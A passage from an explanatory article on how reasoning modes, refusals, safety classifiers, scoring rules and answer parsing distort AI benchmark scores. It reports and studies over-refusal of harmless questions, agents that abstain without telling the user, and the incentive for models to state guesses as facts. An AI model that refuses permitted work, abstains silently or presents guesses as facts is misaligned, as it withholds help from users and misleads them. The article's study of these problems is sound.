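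Some of Greenblatt's results fit this explanation. On generated arithmetic problems, GPT-5.1 scored 15.7% without reasoning, while the older GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 15.8%. The newer model may be no better at arithmetic in one pass, or this format may hide its ability. But training a model to reason doesn't always lead to low scores, since Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.2% on the same problems.

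Small changes to the prompt can also cause large losses. Adding a count to 100 after each arithmetic problem lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points, to 31.8%, while giving it ten copies of each problem raised the score to 68.3%. The added numbers can't have removed 21 points of ability. But Brauer and colleagues cite a result of Greenblatt's in which a count to 300 raised the same model's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

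The cause of a similar loss is clearer for Qwen3.5-397B. The model scored about 90% on multiplication without filler, but close to zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. Baherwani and colleagues found that it had switched from short answers to long ones. The low score came from this change, so it is weak evidence of how well the model can multiply.

When a model scores lower without chain of thought, it is difficult to tell how much of the drop comes from needing written steps and how much from being unused to answering without them. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, twice as many as it solved without reasoning. Some of that gain must come from the extra steps, but some may come from letting the model work the way it was trained to.

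High scores without chain of thought are easier to interpret than low ones. If we can rule out memorised answers and hidden reasoning tokens, Astra's 92% on ARC-AGI-1 shows that it can solve most of those puzzles without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.5's 28% may mean that it can't solve the rest, or only that it doesn't solve them when it has to answer immediately. So some of the improvement from one model to the next could be in answering immediately rather than in the ability to solve the puzzles.

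## How do refusals lower a score?

Refusals lower the first factor in the formula, the share of questions the model attempts. The loss is often small on a broad benchmark, because few questions touch on subjects that developers restrict, but it can be very large on a narrow one. On one set of science questions, refusals moved a leading model from second place to 94th. The meaning of such a fall depends on why the answers are missing, but graders often record different reasons in the same way.

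### Four events behind a missing answer

Safety refusals and abstentions come from the model itself. A developer may also run a classifier, a separate AI system that checks each request and can stop the main model from responding. A blocked request either gets no answer or goes to a weaker model.

| Event | What decides | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | The model | A reply that declines, often with a reason |
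| Abstention | The model | A reply such as "I don't know" |
| Block | A separate classifier | No answer, or one that breaks off partway |
| Rerouting | A separate classifier | An answer from another model |

A grader that can only mark responses right or wrong counts refusals, abstentions and blocks as wrong. When a question is rerouted to another model, the grader marks that model's answer instead.

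A grader that marks every response either right or wrong counts refusals as wrong. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 784 factual questions with reasoning off. It got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined to answer 147. A two-way grader would report 30% right and 70% wrong, although the model declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions counted as wrong.

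All 147 of these abstentions were on questions about facts from after the model's training data ended. The model declined none of the 296 older questions, but got 156 of them wrong. The mention of a recent year seems to have triggered the abstentions, rather than uncertainty about the answer. The model was right on 28% of the recent questions it did attempt. At that rate, attempting the other 147 would have added about 41 correct answers, or five points, to its score. Most of the recent questions came from files written to provoke refusals, so the abstention rate isn't typical.

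Blocks can be harder to notice than abstentions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a blocked request sent through the API, the interface that programs use, returns code 200 and a stop reason. Code 200 normally means the request succeeded, so a testing program that checks only for error codes would treat the block as an ordinary response and find no correct answer in it.

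### When another model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. The API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback to the other model. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

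Restricted subjects can come up far more often in benchmarks than in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallbacks mainly affected four of the company's benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

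Vals AI calculated some scores twice, once using the fallback model's answers and once counting those answers as failures. The GPQA figures below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The rest come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the version released in September. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

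| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a fallback | Score with fallback | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5.1 | not given | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | not given | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index moves by only one point, so it doesn't show how much refusals affect GPQA, where Fable 5 falls from second place to 94th. The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points, which must come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them. Fable 5 therefore attempted at most 62.4% of the questions. It got 55.56% of the whole set right, so at least 89% of its attempts were correct. The lower score shows how much science the classifier blocks and is almost useless as a measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

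On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, and neither published score is close to that rate. The published scores correspond to 60 solved tasks, including those 28. Only 16% of the tasks with a fallback were solved. The flagged tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap, so we can't assume that the model would have solved 42% of the full set.

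A score that includes fallback answers measures a combination of models, and the other model's share can be large. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for a test called ProgramBench. Evaluators may not notice the switch, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

In long tasks, the switch or refusal can come partway through. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 on several sets of data-analysis tasks. On most sets, the majority of refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format common for gene-activity data. Anthropic says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the data that comes with a harmless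 question can trigger a block. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back, so one flagged file can affect every later step.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and passed 22.8% of those it completed by itself. On tasks that involved a switch, the pass rate was 17.6%. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8%, so the switch probably lowered the score, although the tasks with a switch were different from those without one.

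Developers can also change a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, measured 54.8% on its software engineering test after the re-release, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August and now uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry. A score for such a system is hard to interpret without the test date and the name of the fallback model.

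Versions of a model can also differ in how readily they abstain. On a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.

### Why models refuse harmless questions

A developer who uses a classifier can directly decide how many harmless requests to block. When the model itself refuses a harmless question, its training is usually the cause. Two early tests of this over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, date from 2024. Some XSTest questions are harmless but share words with dangerous ones, similar to "How do I blow up a balloon?"

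Such tests still help find causes, but refusal rates on benchmarks in regular use are more informative about current systems. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Not all of these were over-refusals, since some questions on those subjects may be dangerous, but most science exam questions aren't.

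Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which part of the training causes over-refusal. Safety training usually includes harmful requests paired with model answers, and those answers tend to have two parts, a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and a reason. Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the safety answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

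| Safety answers used in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason only, always naming the harmful act | 80% |
| 15 different refusal sentences, then reason | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% |

The model complied with 2–6% of clearly harmful requests in every version, so the differences come almost entirely from harmless questions. The phrase added in the last row expresses no refusal, yet it lowered the share of harmless questions answered nearly as much as the stock sentence did. Kim and Kim conclude that training on a fixed, repeated pattern makes the model react to surface features of a question. Moving the stock sentence from the start of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%.

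They tested this explanation by adding the stock sentence only to training answers to requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% when no training answer had a stock sentence. When the sentence was tied to any one of four other words, the model answered 88–90% of those questions. The evidence is less clear for "money". The share of harmless money questions the model answered fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the sentence was tied to any of the other words.

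The form of the safety answers hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six ordinary benchmarks, which stayed between 53% and 54%. Over-refusal can change by 30 points or more without affecting the average score on a typical set of benchmarks, because few of the questions contain alarming words. Scores on a medical or security benchmark would be more affected. These percentages apply only to small models trained with a few hundred safety examples, and developers of leading models use much larger and more varied training.

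### Training for tone changes refusals too

Refusal rates can also shift after training that has nothing to do with safety. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on real conversations in which GPT-4o had been told to make the assistant's replies sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They also trained two of the models on cold, purely informative versions, then compared the models on several tests, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

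Before warmth or cold training, 633 of Llama-70B's 14,000 MedQA answers (4.5%) were refusals. The number fell to 50 (0.4%) after warmth training and rose to 710 (5.1%) after cold training. Llama-8B's refusals similarly fell from 708 to 56 after warmth training. The researchers had reworded the exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. This may explain why the original Llama models refused so often, since a model that answers an exam question about a patient may still decline to diagnose a user's relative.

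But training a model to be warmer doesn't always reduce refusals. Mistral-Small's refusals rose from 60 to 91 on MedQA, and from 14 to 147 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Qwen-32B's refusals rose on TriviaQA but fell by more than half on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An evaluator can't predict from the type of training whether refusals will rise or fall.

The counts are also rough, because Ibrahim and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot", "as an AI" and "I do not have", which appear in both safety refusals and admissions of ignorance. The search may miss a warm model's refusal if it is worded in a friendlier way, or count an answer as a refusal because it includes "I can't imagine how hard this is". On a separate set of harmful requests, where a judge model assessed the replies, warm and original models refused at similar rates, so warmth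 training doesn't seem to have weakened the safety training in general.

Changes like these can distort a comparison even when refusals aren't what it is meant to measure. On MedQA, the researchers removed refusals before calculating accuracy, so the warm Llama-70B was scored on 583 more answers than the original. If all the additional answers were wrong, they alone would raise its error rate by about four points. Across the five models, warmth training raised the MedQA error rate by 8.6 points on average, and most models' refusal counts changed far less than Llama-70B's. Refusals therefore can't explain the main finding, but they could explain part of the difference between the original and warm Llama-70B.

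### When a reasoning model decides to refuse

A model that answers at once has to commit to refusing or helping in its first few words, while a reasoning model can decide as it writes its chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each request they generated five chains of thought, and from each chain five final answers. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

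If a model decides whether to refuse before it starts to reason, its chain of thought shouldn't affect the decision. If instead one chain always leads to a refusal and another always leads to compliance, the scores for that request have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but zero within each chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues found many requests close to this second pattern. In all four models, the standard deviation fell considerably once the chain was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a fixed chain averaged 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model would refuse.

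They then took requests for which the chain clearly decided the outcome, cut the chain off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. This model learned to reason by imitating a larger one and had no documented safety training of its own at that stage. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

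A borderline question can therefore produce a refusal in one run and an answer in the next, and a benchmark that runs each question once will record one or the other by chance. Turning reasoning on or off could also change the refusal rate, since it changes the point at which the model must either answer or refuse. The experiments varied the chain of thought but did not remove it, so they don't show whether reasoning makes refusals more or less common. In the results of Zhao and colleagues described earlier, reasoning made abstentions more common in some models and less common in others.

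If a model scores differently on sensitive subjects with reasoning on and off, part of the difference may come from how often it refuses to answer. Evaluators can check this by comparing how many questions the model attempted in each mode.

### Refusing and being unable

A developer can also limit misuse by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which lowers the score by reducing the model's ability rather than by making it refuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The loss is modest, perhaps because much of hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had no reason to remove.

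When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks with flagged requests blocked, the model made no progress. This result doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to hack. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at its launch described it as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

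A log of the individual answers helps to distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one blocked by its safeguards, because the first will usually try and fail, while the second makes no attempt. The log is less useful when a model abstains, since the model may have been able to do the task. Official testers ask for versions with safeguards off because they need to know what a model could do if the safeguards failed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that its results, obtained with cyber safeguards disabled, don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

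## How should a refused question be counted?

Evaluators often can't get a version of a model with its safeguards off, and even that version may abstain, so they have to decide how refused questions affect the score. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Evaluators can count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave the question out, penalize wrong answers but not refusals, or report the refusals separately.

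### The same answers under different rules

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and refuses 30. Model B gets 58 right and 40 wrong, and refuses 2. In the formulas below, C, W and R are the numbers of correct, wrong and refused questions, and N is the total.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | C / N | 50% | 58% |
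| Drop refusals | C / (C + W) | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| Charge one point per wrong answer | C − W | 30 | 18 |
| F-score | 2C / (2N − R) | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Report all three counts | C, W, R | 50, 20, 30 | 58, 40, 2 |

Model B leads by eight points when refusals count as wrong, while A leads by twelve when they are dropped or when each wrong answer loses a point. The models are almost level on the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the scores under the first two rules. With a penalty of 0.4 points per wrong answer, both models score 42, and A leads with any larger penalty.

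The three counts don't rank the models. But a reader can calculate every other row from them, and can't recover them if the report gives only a single percentage.

### What happens when refused questions drop out

Dropping the refusals treats Model A as if it would have got 71.4% of the refused questions right, or about 21 of the 30. That would be reasonable if the model refused at random, but a model that has some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong refuses mostly hard ones, so its percentage comes from an easier test than the other model's. In the extreme case, a model that answers one question correctly and refuses the other 99 scores 100%.

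The bias can be large in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction always to answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
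| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Dropping refusals gives GPT-5-mini a score of 43% on its first run, twice its score when it had to answer. Only about 9% of the additional answers it gave when it had to answer were right. Counting refusals as wrong is also misleading here, but less so. It puts o4-mini 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points once both models answered nearly everything.

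Evaluators can avoid any assumption about the refused questions by giving bounds. The lower bound counts them all as wrong and the upper bound counts them all as right:

C / N ≤ accuracy if the model had answered everything ≤ (C + R) / N

Model A's accuracy lies between 50% and 80%, and Model B's between 58% and 60%. The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model could answer more questions. Model A would match Model B by getting 8 to 10 of its 30 refused questions right, depending on how Model B would do on the two it refused. Bounds are less helpful for a model that refuses a lot, such as GPT-5-mini, whose first run gives a range from 16.0% to 79.2%.

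Models can also refuse questions well within their ability. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with questions and supporting documents that every leading model they tested had answered correctly, then altered them. Some alterations made a question unanswerable, while others were slight enough that a competent model should still have answered. GPT-4o wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable questions on one of their two tests. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would greatly understate its ability to answer, so no single correction works for every model.

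### When does it pay to answer?

A penalty for wrong answers implies a level of confidence below which a model should refuse. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, it can expect this score from answering:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for refusing, only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To set the threshold at some chosen confidence t, the evaluator makes the penalty

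L = t / (1 − t)

Then 1 + L = 1 / (1 − t), so L / (1 + L) = t, and answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t.

| Threshold t | 0 | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The evaluator can create the same incentive by giving t points for a refusal and none for a wrong answer. Both versions are old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, and some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers.

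The penalty for a wrong answer has to be judged against the reward for a right one. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the prompt offers 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score once the chance of being right exceeds 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. A blind pick from four options has a 25% chance, so guessing raises the expected score under the two smaller penalties. The researchers had removed the right option from every question, but one version of their prompt didn't indicate this. A model that guessed when given that version may simply have followed the stated rule.

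### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy sets L to zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. Guessing a random date earns a point about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build a broader argument on this. They imagine two similar models, one that always admits when it is unsure and one that guesses instead. The one that guesses gets higher accuracy. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so they end up favouring models that state guesses as facts. Of ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale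 on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra tests for false statements won't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose penalizing wrong answers on the main benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

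Their 2026 paper tests how scoring affects whether a simple method for reducing false answers looks worthwhile. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried a one-point penalty. The same happened with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method even though it reduces false answers. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method helped at every penalty above zero. Results also improved at zero penalty, but there the researchers used a different technique, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

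The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute. Its claim about developers is plausible but less certain, because the experiment shows which methods each rule favours but doesn't compare models developed under different rules.

### Penalties measure caution too

The main objection to penalties is that they make the score depend on how readily a model guesses as well as on what it knows. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* by giving five open models the same SimpleQA questions under four prompts that urged different degrees of caution. One of their measures in effect subtracts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Across the four prompts, with the models' weights unchanged, its standard deviation averaged 47% of its mean, compared with 31% for plain accuracy and 22% for the F-score. The score clearly changed with the prompt, although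 the 47% somewhat exaggerates the problem because a penalty can bring the mean close to zero and inflate the ratio.

Measures that ignore right answers can favour caution even more. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The rate would be 40% for Model A and 95% for Model B. In one Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the best rate, at 1%. In another, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy.

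An open rubric should answer the objection, because a model can adjust its caution when it is given the penalty for a mistake. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than they would have scored by refusing every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

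Moon then had a program decide instead of the models, releasing an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program answered 46% of the questions, compared with 7% when the models decided with the extra line. If a refusal earns half a point, the program scored 0.092 points per question more than refusing everything would, compared with 0.025 for the models' own decisions. This raised the score without any change in the models' abilities, but Moon had calibrated the estimates on answers to the same questions, which inflates the result, and the advantage could disappear when the calibration came from a different dataset.

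A score for the finished product should take caution into account, because users are worse off with a model that invents answers. But caution is a confound when measuring what the weights store, which is why penalties for wrong answers became controversial in estimates of model size.

### Asking the refused questions again

Pan and colleagues separate knowledge from caution by running the test in two passes:

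1. The model answers every question under a prompt that allows it to refuse.
2. It gets the refused questions again, with an instruction always to answer and ten examples in which every question has an answer.
3. The evaluator counts any remaining refusal as wrong.

Adding the right answers from both passes gives an estimate of a model's accuracy without refusals. Suppose Model A gets 9 of its 30 refused questions right on the second pass, and Model B gets 1 of its 2. Both then score 59%, and they differ only in when they choose to answer.

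The second pass also shows how good those choices were. Model A would have been wrong on 70% of the questions it refused, but was wrong on only 29% of those it answered. Pan and colleagues turn such counts into a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a question's chance of being refused and its chance of being answered wrongly. One run doesn't reveal these chances, so they assume that each comes from a hidden variable and that the two variables follow a joint bell curve. They find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts (answered or refused, right or wrong) and convert it:

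Refusal Index = (6 / π) × arcsin(ρ / 2)

For Model A, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. A model that refused at random would score 0, and one with perfect ordering would score 1. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

The index varied by only 9% of its mean across the four prompts, so it depends much less on caution than the other measures do. But it ranked models less consistently than plain accuracy did across eight test settings. Its agreement score was 0.47, compared with 0.87 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is fairly weak and needs large datasets.

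A right answer on the second pass shows that the model could produce it, though perhaps by luck. Suppose Model A's 30 refused questions each had four options. If it answered 2 correctly without guessing and guessed at random on the other 28, it could get 9 right. Luck matters much less when the model has to supply a name. A right answer also doesn't show that a user would have received it, since the model refused when it was allowed to.

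Wrong answers on the second pass are weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. It may have stored a fact it can't recall in that format or without reasoning, as in the passage tests by Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5-mini's extra answers included almost ten wrong ones for each right one. Most of its refusals were therefore sensible unless the scoring deducted less than about a tenth of a point for a wrong answer.

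The method is designed for abstentions, and Pan and colleagues warn that it may not work for safety refusals. A model instructed to always answer may still refuse questions it treats as dangerous, and the instruction can't unblock a request stopped by a separate classifier. If every refusal persists, the third step returns the score to the lower bound.

### What current factual benchmarks do

Benchmarks score refusals differently. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report only the accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know". It also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. This doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error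 of zero. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts abstention as right only when the answer is unknowable, such as when the question is about an invented person. It counts abstention as wrong when the question is about a real fact from before the model's training cutoff.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalizes wrong guesses and reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, publishes a net score from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones and refusals are not penalized. The company applies this scoring only to factual questions, because a failed attempt at a coding task can still be useful. Its overall Intelligence Index uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate instead of the net score. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, they make up 10% and 5% of the index, respectively. With those weights, Model A would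 beat Model B on this test by about 53 to 40.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer and also reports plain accuracy. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with an undisclosed penalty are closer to ordinary use, where people rarely state how confident an answer has to be.

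All of these rules require the evaluator to recognize a refusal, which can be difficult when a model hedges. In *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, one system clearly refused none of the ten unanswerable questions in a run but hedged on most of them. It looks reliable only if hedges count as abstentions. The judge model's refusal labels matched human labels in only 45 of 80 such cases, while labels from a simple set of rules matched in 67.

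An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may abstain without saying so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks on which agents should abstain. In 17.8% of runs on those tasks, the agent avoided the harmful step but never said that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user learns nothing from them. Giving them full credit would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 points.

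## How do filler, templates and answer parsing change a score?

A grading program has to recognize right answers as well as refusals. In one test, changing only the rule for finding the answer in a model's response changed the model's score by 36 points. The requested answer format can also affect how well the model reasons, and a length limit can stop the model before it answers.

### One question, from prompt to mark

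Suppose a question on a benchmark is which planet has the shortest year, and the options are A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Mars and D) Earth. The correct answer in the key is B. The software first puts the question into a chat template, a layout with markers that indicate where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts an answer from it and compares that answer with the key.

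The table shows how two plausible rules would mark six invented replies. Rule 1 takes everything after "Answer:" and accepts only "B". Rule 2 takes the last capital A, B, C or D that stands alone as a word.

| Reply | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: B | right | right | right |
| It must be B. | wrong | right | right |
| Answer: B. Mercury | wrong | right | right |
| Answer: B. A year on Mercury lasts 88 days. | wrong | wrong | right |
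| Answer: B, though A has the longest day. | wrong | wrong | right |
| I'd choose A, since it can't be B. | wrong | right | wrong |

A person would accept five of the replies. Rule 1 accepts one, because it fails if a reply restates the option or leaves out the label. Rule 2 accepts four, including the only wrong one. In the fourth reply, it misreads the first word of "A year on Mercury" as option A. Maths benchmarks often tell the model to put its final answer in a box using a typesetting command, and a program that looks only for the box finds no answer in a reply without one.

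*Inference for Reasoning Models* had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test once, then scored the same replies with three rules for extracting the final answer. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "the answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

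Written reasoning contains numbers and letters that a grading program can extract by mistake instead of the final answer. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, therefore explains how to delete the reasoning before grading.

Parsing errors can also raise a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test of whether models call software tools correctly and refrain when no tool fits. One reasoning model wrote its calls in a format that the parser couldn't read. It scored 10.5% on making the right call but 97.5% on refraining, because the parser treated the unreadable calls as no call. The book excludes this model from its comparison.

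### What the chat template changes

A chat template can make a score unreliable even when the model generates no text and the evaluator only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This older method, which many newer closed models no longer support, assumes that the next token will be the letter. If the template leads the model to start with a phrase such as "The correct answer", the letter comes several tokens later, and the probabilities at the first position are a poor guide to the model's answer.

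*Inference for Reasoning Models* compared scoring methods on 1,000 MMLU questions, using a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. Three methods that suited their prompts gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. Reading the first-token probabilities after a chat template gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between that method and reading a written answer was 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. An evaluator who checked the method only on Mistral would not see how much it lowers the Qwen model's score.

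Many evaluators put a few solved examples before the question, and the order of those examples can also change the score. When the book's author put the same five examples in five different orders, Qwen3-8B's MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A test of one model with five orders can't establish how large the effect usually is, but it does show that evaluators should keep the order fixed.

### Ways to read the answer

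Besides comparing probabilities, an evaluator can search the reply for a pattern or have a second model read it. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared all three methods with human readers in tests of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The two older methods, comparing probabilities and searching for patterns, often underestimated the models being tested, while the models used to extract answers made systematic errors. Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make answers easier to extract, and free text, which gives the model more room to reason.

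Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the errors from pattern matching on a larger scale, with 36 open models and 15 tasks. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. For comparison, a judge model decided whether each reply agreed with the key, and human readers agreed with 97.5% of the judge's decisions in a sample. The table shows how many points pattern matching added or removed:

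| | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −21.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.2 | −20.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | −10.3 |

These losses have two causes. Llama-3 70B ignored the required format on more than 60% of the maths problems, and 29.0 of its 30.4 lost points came from responses in which the program found no answer. Qwen3-32B nearly always followed the format on multiple-choice questions, but the text after "Final answer:" often didn't exactly match the key. It fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B, which lost no points, rose six. Choosing a larger model does not prevent these losses, as the two Qwen3 models show.

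Judge models also vary in accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B agreed with the reference decisions only 50.2% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, while Qwen3-14B agreed 98.6% of the time. JudgeLM, a family of models built for grading, reached at most 66.6%, even with 33 billion parameters. Letting a judge reason before deciding did not make it more accurate.

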